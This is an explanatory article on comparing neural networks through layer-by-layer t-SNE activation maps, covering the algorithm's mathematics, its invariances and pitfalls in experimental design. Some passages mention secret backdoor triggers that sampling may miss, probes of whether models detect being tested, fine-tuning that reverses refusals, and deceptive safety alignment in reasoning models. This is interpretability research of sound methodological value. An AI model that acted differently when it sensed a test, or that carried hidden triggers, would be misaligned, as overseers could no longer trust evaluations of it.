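# Comparing Two Neural Networks with Layer-by-Layer t-SNE Plots of Their Activations

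## What layer-by-layer activation plots show and why people compare them

A layer-by-layer activation plot is a series of scatter plots that shows how a neural network arranges a set of inputs at successive layers. Each dot stands for one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and its colour shows which group the input belongs to. Researchers use these plots to study a single network, and they also compare the plots of two networks, hoping to learn whether the networks work in the same way. They often position the dots with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours in the original data tend to stay near each other.

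### Layers, activations and maps

A neural network computes its output in stages, which researchers call layers. An image classifier takes in pixel values, and its first layer turns them into a new list of numbers. The next layer computes another list from that one, and so on until the last layer produces the output, typically one score per class. The layers in between are hidden layers. In a common design, unit $j$ of layer $l$ computes

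$$a_j^{(l)} = \max\Big(0,\; b_j^{(l)} + \sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)}\, a_k^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

where the $a_k^{(l-1)}$ are the numbers from the layer before, and training sets the weights $w$ and the biases $b$.

A layer's activations are the vector of numbers it computes for a given input. A layer with 1,000 units turns each image into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the original space. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues describe this vector as an alternative, learned representation of the input in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017). A deep layer can place two photographs close together even if they differ in almost every pixel, or far apart even if they look alike.

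People can't visualise 1,000 dimensions, so researchers project the points down to two. Some projections are linear, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Others, such as t-SNE, are nonlinear and aim to preserve local structure. Raghu and Schmidt (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, recommend both kinds for exploring and visualising data before applying more complex methods.

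The researcher then colours each dot by condition, such as the class of an image, whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, or whether an input contains a hidden trigger. t-SNE positions the dots without using these labels, so if dots of one colour cluster together, the activations themselves must contain some structure that corresponds to the condition. The researcher repeats the procedure at several layers to produce the series of plots.

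Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), before it was used on hidden layers. They intended it for many kinds of high-dimensional data, from cell nuclei described by about 30 variables to images with thousands of pixels, and called the resulting two-dimensional picture a map. By 2017, some machine learning papers had included maps of hidden activations. According to Rauber and colleagues, these papers mostly used the maps as illustrations or as broad evidence that a model worked.

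Rauber and colleagues marked misclassified images with triangles, so that a reader could check whether a stray dot in a patch of another colour was an error. They also drew trails that follow each image as training proceeds. A project page at Utrecht University describes trails that fan out from an unstructured centre into well-separated classes, except for a few classes such as class 4, and concludes from this pattern that the network needs more training on class 4.

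### One network across depth

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, give an unusually well-checked example of a series of plots. They studied ResNet50, an image classifier with 177 layers by their count, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Hoyt and Owen recorded its activations on test images not used in training, at the ends of sixteen blocks of layers, from layer 17 to layer 173. At each depth they reduced the activations to 50 principal components, ran t-SNE with the same random seed, and coloured the dots by class.

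Much of what the maps show fits common sense. Trousers are separate from everything else by layer 17. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots start out joined. Sandals separate by layer 69, and sneakers and ankle boots separate from each other by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts stay merged until almost the end, at layer 173. The network's errors follow the same pattern. It classified 987 of 1,000 trouser images correctly but only 768 of 1,000 shirts, and it mistook most of the other shirts for T-shirts, coats or pullovers.

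The bags are unusual because they form two widely separated clusters up to and including layer 49, although they all carry the same label. The clusters touch by about layer 91 and look like a single cluster near the end of the network, at layer 163 or 173.

Hoyt and Owen's explanation is that the training objective does not reward the network for telling one kind of bag from another, so a distinction that is clear in the early layers can fade in later ones without reducing accuracy. The final network still classified 983 of the 1,000 bag images correctly.

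A gap on a t-SNE map is weak evidence that two kinds of bag exist, so they checked another way. At each layer, they used only the bag images to find the direction along which activations vary most, then placed every bag along that line. A histogram of the positions showed two humps by layer 27, if not earlier. The images at one end of the line showed purses with handles or straps standing well clear of the body of the bag. The images at the other end showed clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose straps lie close against the bag.

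The check supports the account of the two clusters, but it also corrects the maps in two places. At the last layer, the map shows one cluster of bags, but the histogram still has two humps that nearly touch, and the images at its ends are still of two quite different kinds. The distinction is therefore weaker in the activations at this layer but still present.

The t-SNE maps show two groups of bags but never place the sandals in two clear groups, even though the sandals' histograms have two humps at intermediate layers. The images at the extremes of those histograms are flat sandals and high-heeled ones. Trousers have a single hump, which is some evidence that the histogram method does not split every class in two. Hoyt and Owen do not explain why the gap between the two groups of bags closes so late in the network.

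### From one network to two

In the same paper, Hoyt and Owen make an informal comparison with a 15-layer VGG network, which they mapped on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. At layers 14 and 18, in that network's numbering, the dots form no separate clouds, and groups only start to appear by layer 30. They point out that this network began training from random weights, whereas the clothing network started from weights trained on ImageNet. That may well be the reason, but the two networks also differ in design and in the images they classify, and the maps cannot show which difference matters.

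*Learning Using a Single Forward Pass* (Somasundaram, Mishra and Borthakur, 2024) tests a new training method, SPELA (Solo Pass Embedded Learning Algorithm), against the established one, backpropagation. Backpropagation measures the error at the output and passes it back through every layer to adjust the weights. SPELA trains each layer separately, with no backward pass. Each layer has a fixed set of vectors, one per class, spread evenly over a sphere, and training adjusts the layer so that an image's activations point towards the vector for its class. To classify a new image, the network picks the class whose vector is closest in angle to the activations. Its appeal is that it uses less memory, which matters on small devices.

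One pair of t-SNE maps shows the output layer of a SPELA network before and after training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network takes 784 pixel values and has a hidden layer of 1,024 units and an output layer of ten. Before training, the ten digits overlapped heavily on the map. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), they formed ten distinct clusters, and the network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Rauber and colleagues had already mapped the same digits for a network trained in the usual way. After 100 epochs, its last hidden layer, of 1,000 units, also separated the digits clearly, and that design classified 98.52% of the test images correctly.

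People compare these maps in the hope that two networks that arrange the data in the same way may have learned the same thing, even if one was trained with a method that takes less compute. They have the same hope when they compress a model, fine-tune it, or retrain it from a new seed, and compare its maps with the original's.

However, some resemblance between the plots is almost guaranteed. SPELA trains every layer to gather the images of a class around one direction. A backpropagation network must also separate the classes somewhere before its output to classify them. If two networks both classify the same ten classes well, plots of their layers near the output will probably both show about ten patches of colour.

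### Three claims in one figure

A pair of similar-looking map series can seem to support any of these claims:

- The conditions separate inside one network.
- Two networks have similar activations.
- Two networks behave alike.

They need different evidence, and a reader can slide down the list without noticing.

Separation means that, in one network at one layer, inputs from different conditions occupy different regions of the original space. This claim is the closest to what a map displays, but the obvious explanation for the separation can still be wrong. Rauber and colleagues mapped 2,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and scored each map by its neighbourhood hit, the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that belong to its class. The map of the raw pixels scored 89.12%. They then mapped the last hidden layer of a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units and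 random weights. They expected a much worse map, but it scored 83.78%. Training improved the separation dramatically, but most of the grouping by class was there before training.

Such a network is useless as a classifier. The untrained SPELA network scored 8.94% on MNIST, about what guessing achieves with ten digits. A network can therefore produce a map with well-grouped colours and still classify at chance level, so it makes sense to print a map of the raw inputs or of an untrained network beside it.

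Similarity of activations is a relation between two sets of vectors that two networks compute from the same inputs. Two networks can both separate the classes without having similar activations. For example, two clothing classifiers could each keep all ten classes apart while one placed bags near shoes and the other placed them near shirts, or while one kept purses and clutches apart to the end and the other merged them immediately. The two trained digit networks are also hard to compare because one map came from vectors of ten numbers and the other from vectors of 1,000, which have no matching coordinates. t-SNE plots hide this difference because they show every network on two axes. A proper comparison needs a measure that works on the original vectors whatever their length, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs.

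Two networks are behaviourally equivalent if their outputs agree, within a stated tolerance, over a stated set or distribution of inputs. For example, two digit classifiers might count as equivalent if they give the same answer on at least 99% of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set.

Networks trained with SPELA and with backpropagation do not meet a standard like that. A later version of the paper by Somasundaram and colleagues reports both methods' mean test accuracies after 200 epochs on each of three image datasets, using the same 784-1024-10 design as the mapped SPELA network. The training settings differ from those behind the map, and SPELA's MNIST figure is slightly lower.

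| Images | Backpropagation | SPELA | Least possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.40% | 94.49% | 3.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.89% | 85.00% | 6.9% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 88.81% | 76.36% | 12.5% |

The last column follows from the fact that two classifiers that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so any gap between their accuracies must come from images on which they differ. On KMNIST, the two networks give different answers for at least one image in eight. On MNIST, the SPELA network's error rate is 5.5%, more than three times its counterpart's 1.6%.

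The true disagreement may be larger, because accuracy does not show which images a network gets wrong. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on as many as 10% of images if they never get the same image wrong. Measuring the actual disagreement requires comparing their outputs on each input. Comparing activations at one layer is not enough, because later layers may use similar activations differently.

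## How t-SNE turns activations into a two-dimensional map

The t-SNE algorithm converts the distances between activation vectors into probabilities that describe which points are neighbours. It then moves dots around a plane until probabilities computed from their positions match the original ones as closely as possible. The resulting map therefore does not show the original distances to scale. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (Hinton and Roweis, 2002) introduced this approach, known as SNE. The "t" refers to a later change to the formula for the probabilities in the plane.

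### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the activation vectors of $n$ inputs at one layer. Around each point $x_i$, t-SNE centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, which gives every other point a weight that falls with its squared distance from $x_i$. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

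This is the chance of drawing $x_j$ when picking one neighbour of $x_i$ at random in proportion to the weights. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

If a point has three others at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and the bandwidth is 1, the weights are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each weight by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

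Users do not set the bandwidths themselves. They choose one perplexity for the whole dataset, and the algorithm finds the bandwidth that gives each point that perplexity:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If $k$ neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity is $k$, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the example, the entropy is 0.79 bits and the perplexity is about 1.7, because the nearest neighbour has most of the probability, the next has a little, and the last has almost none.

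Suppose the user asks for a perplexity of 2. Entropy rises with bandwidth, so a binary search can find the bandwidth that gives this perplexity, about 1.16 here. The probabilities become 0.727, 0.236 and 0.036. Real datasets need larger perplexities. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range and used 40 in their experiments. Because every point must have the same perplexity, points in dense regions get smaller bandwidths than isolated points.

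These probabilities are lopsided. An isolated point may have a high probability of drawing some member of a dense cluster, while that member has almost no probability of drawing the isolated point. t-SNE averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The $p_{ij}$ add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered a simpler formula, with one Gaussian width and one total for all pairs, but it gives an outlier tiny values everywhere, so the position of the outlier's dot has little effect on the loss that t-SNE minimizes. With the averaged formula, the values for any one point add up to at least $1/(2n)$, which is enough for every dot's position to affect the loss significantly.

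### The crowding problem

Each input also gets a dot $y_i$ in the plane. SNE used Gaussian weights there too, and the dots tended to bunch up in the middle of its maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton trace this to a lack of room in the plane, which they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can.

A plane also has too little area to hold all the points that lie at moderate distances in a high-dimensional space. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. If points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, nearly all of those within distance 2 of a given point are therefore more than distance 1 away. A map that shows the closest neighbours accurately has to place these moderately distant points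 much too far out. In SNE, each of them then exerts a slight inward pull, and the combined pull of thousands of them squeezes the map together and closes the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE replaces the Gaussian in the plane with a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tails fall off far more slowly:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\big(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\big)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \big(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\big)^{-1}}$$

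The three neighbours from the example, originally at distances 1, 2 and 3, show the effect. If the nearest one sits at distance 1 in the map, and we ignore the averaging step and all other points, the other two must sit at about 2.8 and 10.4 to reproduce the ratios between the three probabilities. Moderately distant points can now sit far away without pulling the map inwards, which leaves room for gaps between clusters.

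Heavy tails may not explain t-SNE's success. In *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, Lee and Verleysen (2011) note that a related method, NeRV, performed as well as t-SNE without them. They argue that the advantage comes instead from the Gaussian probabilities in the original space, which do not change when every squared distance grows by the same amount.

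### Moving the dots

t-SNE scores a map by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the $q_{ij}$ reproduce the $p_{ij}$:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The cost is zero for a perfect match and positive otherwise, and it penalizes separating neighbours more than placing distant points close together. A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$, which are neighbours drawn too far apart, adds $0.01 \ln 10 = 0.023$ to the cost. If the values are swapped, two distant points are drawn too close together, and the pair's own term is $-0.0023$. This error still raises the total cost slightly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and the excess leaves less for other pairs.

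Substituting the formula for $q_{ij}$ splits the cost into two parts that depend on the map:

$$C = \text{constant} + \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log\!\big(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\big) + \log \sum_{k \neq l} \big(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\big)^{-1}$$

The middle term shrinks as neighbours move together, and the last term shrinks as all the dots spread out. Write $w_{ij}$ for $(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}$. Differentiating gives the gradient, the direction in which moving dot $i$ raises the cost fastest:

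$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\, w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j) \;-\; 4 \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}\, w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)$$

Gradient descent moves each dot a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. The sum with $p_{ij}$ pulls the dot towards its neighbours, and the sum with $q_{ij}$ pushes it away from every other dot. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from a tiny random cloud of dots and took 1,000 steps, adding part of the previous step to each one as momentum. The cost function has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

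They also used a trick called early exaggeration, multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50 steps. This strengthens the pull between neighbours without changing the push, so groups of neighbours contract into tight clumps with empty space around them. The clumps can then move past one another into a better arrangement. *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (Van der Maaten, 2014) used a factor of 12 for 250 steps. Its algorithms also cut the work per step from about $n^2$ to about $n \log n$ operations, which made maps of millions of points feasible.

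Early exaggeration may itself form the clusters in a t-SNE map. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that with suitable settings it makes the dots of a well-defined cluster contract exponentially fast. Under those conditions, t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering, an older method that finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities. When they tried their settings on 10,000 handwritten digits, the exaggeration phase did essentially all of the clustering, and the remaining steps rearranged the result. They warn against treating spectral clustering and t-SNE as independent checks on each other.

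### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Now add 100 to each squared distance in the example and keep the bandwidth at 1.

| Neighbour | Distance before | Distance after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10.05 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 10.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | 3 | 10.44 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

C used to be three times as far away as A and is now only 4% further, yet the probabilities are identical. Every weight has shrunk by the same factor, $e^{-50}$, and dividing by the total removes it. For any constant $c$ and any bandwidth,

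$$\frac{e^{-(\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(\|x_i - x_k\|^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

Since this holds at every bandwidth, the perplexity search finds the same $\sigma_i$ as before. The $p_{ij}$ and the loss for every possible map stay the same, so t-SNE produces the same map if it starts from the same positions.

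Points with these enlarged distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra axis and moving it $\sqrt{c/2}$ along that axis. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{c/2}$ on each of two new axes, which adds $c$ to their squared distance.

Overall scale cancels too. If every distance grows by a factor $s$, a bandwidth of $s\sigma_i$ leaves each exponent as it was:

$$\frac{s^2 \|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2 (s\sigma_i)^2} = \frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

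The search therefore picks $s\sigma_i$, and the probabilities do not change. This is convenient when one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, but it also keeps the map from showing the difference in size.

Verma, in *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, combines the two invariances in a small example. It starts with three pairwise values of 5, 10 and 10, treated here as squared distances. Adding 10,000 to each and then dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. The three points are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE treats them as it did before.

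This insensitivity can be useful when activations are noisy. Suppose each activation vector consists of a signal plus independent noise in each of its $D$ coordinates. The noise increases all the squared distances by about the same amount, and t-SNE cancels the shared part of the increase. The increases are so similar in high dimensions because, as Lee and Verleysen show, the standard deviation of the squared length of Gaussian noise is only $\sqrt{2/D}$ times its mean.

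If noise adds 100 to the squared distances on average, the amount added to each typically deviates from that average by about 4.5 in 1,000 dimensions and about 0.45 in 100,000. These deviations do not cancel. A deviation of 4.5 would often reorder neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, but one of 0.45 rarely would.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became more nearly equal, but the map kept its two clusters. A result from van der Maaten and Hinton also fits the idea that a map can filter out noise. They classified handwritten digits by the label of the nearest neighbour and got 5.75% wrong using the original 784 pixel values, but 5.13% wrong using the two map coordinates. That map came from a variant of t-SNE that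 computes similarities with random walks, so the result is only indirect evidence for the standard method.

Lee and Verleysen tested the cancellation more directly by changing the formula so that each point's zero distance to itself counted in the total. This blocks the cancellation, and the maps preserved neighbourhoods much less well. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. When the data contained pairs of noisy copies of the same digit, standard t-SNE kept the two copies together but did poorly on larger neighbourhoods. A modified formula that disregarded the shortest distances did better. Activations from several lightly edited versions of one prompt might cause the same problem.

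A t-SNE map does not show how large the differences in distance were between the original activations. Two networks can produce the same map even if points from different classes are three times as far apart as points within a class in one network and only 4% further apart in the other. Bergam and colleagues build on this to prove that even perfectly separated clusters on a map can come from data with almost no separation.

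Many researchers, including Hoyt and Owen, run PCA before t-SNE. The additive invariance is then no longer exact, because PCA discards many of the directions that hold the added distance. Even so, in Bergam and colleagues' tests, datasets with very different degrees of separation gave similar maps after PCA.

### What the objective rewards and ignores

The cost is lowest when points that are close neighbours in the original space sit close together on the map. Keeping strangers apart matters less. Every point also needs company, because its $p_{ij}$ add up to at least $1/2n$, so even an extreme outlier ends up fairly near some other dots. The objective takes little or no account of the following:

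- A constant added to all squared distances, or a change in the overall scale.
- The density of a region, since each point's bandwidth adapts to it.
- The distance between points that are already far apart. At a bandwidth of 1, distances of 10 and 20 give weights of about $10^{-22}$ and $10^{-87}$, and both are zero for practical purposes.
- The orientation of the map. Only distances between dots enter the formula, so a rotated or mirrored map scores the same and the axes have no meaning.
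- The colours, and whatever later layers do with the activations.

### PCA and UMAP

PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, so large distances dominate the result. It can show the broad layout of the data while placing unrelated points on top of each other. Its axes are fixed directions in the original space, and it gives the share of the total variance they capture. This share would reveal the added constant that t-SNE cancels, because as the constant grows, the share captured by two axes falls towards $2/(n-1)$, or 0.2% for 1,000 points.

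UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is much closer to t-SNE. It also pulls neighbours together and pushes other dots apart, but it scores each pair separately instead of making all the similarities add up to 1. According to *ActUp* (2023), it also subtracts an offset based on each point's nearest-neighbour distance and computes the push from only a fixed number of other points at a time. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich and Böhm, 2022) shows that UMAP's sampling method distorts the objective in a way that makes clusters tighter. How UMAP measures similarity in the original space seems to matter less, since *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) reports that a simpler measure barely changed its maps. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) notes that leaving t-SNE's exaggeration on for the whole run makes its maps look more like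 UMAP's. UMAP does not share t-SNE's exact additive invariance, but it has a similar weakness. When Bergam and colleagues gave it a dataset of single cells and a copy whose points were all nearly the same distance apart, it drew much the same clusters for both, in different positions.

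## Stating the claim and collecting the activations

t-SNE can draw nearly the same map from very different activations, so two matching maps mean little unless the researcher decided in advance what would count as a difference. Before drawing anything, it helps to write the claim down and then collect inputs, activations and control networks that could prove it wrong. Plotting cannot repair a mistake at this stage. If every harmful prompt in the data is about chemistry and every harmless one is about cooking, no map can show whether a network responds to the harm or to the chemistry.

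### Writing down the claim

A testable claim names the networks, the inputs, the conditions, the layers and the measurement, along with a result that would count against it. Suppose a company has compressed a chatbot and wants to know whether the smaller model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. "The two models look similar inside" can't fail, because any two maps look similar in some respect. A version that can fail might read:

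> At layers 8, 16 and 24, the compressed model separates these 300 harmful requests from these 300 harmless ones as well as the original does. The claim fails if the compressed model's silhouette score at any of these layers is lower than the lowest score among five copies of the original fine-tuned with other random seeds.

The silhouette score, which runs from -1 to 1, compares distances within groups to distances between them. The five copies show how much the score varies by chance. The claim covers separation only, not behaviour.

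### What "no visible difference" is worth

Two similar t-SNE maps are evidence that the networks are alike only if a difference large enough to matter would have made the maps look different, and often it would not have.

The sample may not include any inputs on which the two networks differ. Suppose two chatbots behave differently on one request in 1,000, and the researcher draws 600 requests at random. The chance that the sample contains none of those requests is $0.999^{600}$, or about 55%. The researcher would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single stray dot among 3,000 is easy to overlook. If the difference depends on a secret trigger phrase, random sampling may never find it.

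The choice of activations can hide a difference too. Most language models process text from left to right in pieces called tokens, and the activations at the first token can't depend on anything that comes later. If every prompt opens with the same start-of-text token, that token has the same activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so a map of them shows no separation, however the network behaves. t-SNE can also hide a difference between the two networks in how far apart the classes are.

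The company could check the method directly by running the whole procedure on a network with a known difference of the right size. It could fine-tune a copy of its chatbot to comply with 5% of the harmful requests that the original refuses. If the copy's maps also look just like the original's, the similar maps of the compressed model can't show whether compression caused a change that small.

### Inputs that differ only in the condition

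When dots separate by colour, the cause can be anything that differs between the groups. Researchers often take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, so the groups also differ in topic, length, phrasing and layout.

These differences can be enough to identify the groups almost perfectly. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined two collections that researchers use in this kind of work. One contrasts test questions with ordinary user requests, and the other contrasts harmful with harmless instructions. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each prompt, not activations, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on both. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length alone reached 0.595 on the first collection and 0.799 on the second.

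Matched pairs remove many of these differences. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, had a chatbot write pairs of harmful and harmless questions that began with "How to" and used the same verb. For example, one pair matches how to capture a person with how to capture precious moments on a family trip. They discarded pairs whose harmless question the chatbot refused, checked the rest by hand, and selected 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. The pairs control for verb, format and length, but not fully for topic, because crime and family trips are different subjects.

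Topic is easier to control when the condition is a framing that can be added to any task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs in which the same task appears once as a user's request for help and once as part of a test. According to the paper, this matching makes it unlikely that unrelated features explain the result.

However, each framing still consists of particular words. Noël wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings, paired each test framing with each ordinary-use one to make 36 pairs, and put identical task text in each. For every pair, Noël computed the direction from the average activation under one framing to the average under the other. Changing the tasks barely changed the direction (cosine 0.9995), but changing the framings lowered the cosine to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A finding from one pair of framings may therefore be largely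 about their wording. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably on such a measure takes at least nine framings.

Matched pairs also complicate a t-SNE map. Two prompts that share a task may be each other's nearest neighbours, in which case the map groups dots by task and hides a smaller but consistent effect of the condition. Subtracting each pair's average activation from both prompts' activations before plotting removes what the two have in common.

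### When topic passes for condition

A small invented example shows how the mistake happens. A researcher collects 200 prompts on two topics:

| | Chemistry | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 10 | 90 |

Suppose one coordinate of the activations is 5 for chemistry and -5 for cooking, another is 0.5 for harmful prompts and -0.5 for harmless ones, and every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The topics are ten standard deviations apart and the conditions only one, so a map shows two clusters, one per topic. If the researcher colours the dots by condition and one cluster is 90% red and the other 90% blue, the network appears to detect harm with a few errors.

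The averages are misleading in the same way. The harmful prompts average $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 4$ on the topic coordinate and the harmless ones average $-4$, so the conditions differ by 8 on that coordinate and by only 1 on the harm coordinate.

With 50 prompts in each cell, the gap on the topic coordinate disappears and the gap of 1 remains. The map still has two clusters, but each is half red and half blue. Colouring the dots by topic would have exposed the problem even in the original sample, because each cluster would have been a single colour. But if all the harmful prompts had been about chemistry and all the harmless ones about cooking, the two colourings would have been identical.

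The same error can make two networks look alike. If both networks encode topic but only one encodes harm, their maps will match on the unbalanced sample.

### Published cases of format and source

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a two-by-two design to study evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as multiple choice, so the probes could have succeeded by detecting the layout.

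Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The chat messages had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova sampled them to match the questions' lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Another language model then rewrote chat messages in benchmark layouts without presenting them as a test. Devbunova trained a second probe on a mixture in which both conditions appeared in both formats. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

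| Prompts | Usual training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications followed the layout almost perfectly. It still classified nearly all chat messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with their layout unchanged.

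The second probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation itself. All the ordinary-use prompts, in both formats, came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe may have detected traces of the source.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes misleading evidence that includes a map. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 250 questions from each of three test sets, one meant to require deduction, one induction, and one abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a UMAP map showed three clean clusters, and a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own test set, so the clusters could reflect the three sources just as well as three ways of reasoning.

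Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation. They used regression to remove everything in the activations that the test set, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, and the probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. This result was close to inevitable because test set and reasoning type coincide exactly, so removing what the test set predicts also removes any signal from reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have discarded real signal. They also classified the model's written reasoning, which matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. That is some evidence against three distinct ways of reasoning, but a conclusive test would need questions of all three types in the same format.

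### Which layers and which token

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a 20-token prompt has 20 activation vectors per layer. A t-SNE map needs one vector per prompt, usually the last token's. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activations can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the first word of its reply from them. Zheng and colleagues chose the last token for these reasons. In chat models, it also usually belongs to a fixed template that follows the user's message, so it is the same token for every prompt.

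The last token can miss information that is clearer at other positions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. They found that the first encodes mainly whether the request is harmful and the second mainly whether the model will refuse. The same researchers explain in a post that they looked at these positions because removing the template tokens after the instruction made chat models refuse harmful requests much less often.

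The choice of token position could decide the outcome of a comparison. According to the paper's project page, fine-tuning a model to reverse its refusals barely changed its internal assessment of harmfulness. Maps of activations taken at the end of the instruction might therefore look alike before and after such fine-tuning, even though the model's behaviour has reversed.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so the analyst must also choose whether to record activations before the reasoning or before the answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts at the last token before each. On a PCA map fitted to all the activations together, the centres of the two groups in R1-Qwen-14B were 8.48 apart before the reasoning and 59.11 apart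 before the answer. They reached the second position by immediately inserting the marker that opens the answer, which made the model skip its reasoning, so the larger distance may not hold when the model does reason.

The main alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens. This includes information from the whole prompt, but a signal at one or two tokens can disappear when averaged with many others.

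It is also safer to fix an evenly spaced list of layers in advance, or to show every layer, than to pick the layer with the clearest picture afterwards, because the best layer is often unstable. When Noël resampled the prompts in data from an earlier study, the best-scoring layer moved across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% in the most extreme.

Within a layer, most researchers record the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the network adds its output. The outputs of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, can give different results. Li and Subramani (2025, *Model Internal Sleuthing*) trained probes to identify the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, the probes' accuracy was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs.

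### Very large activations

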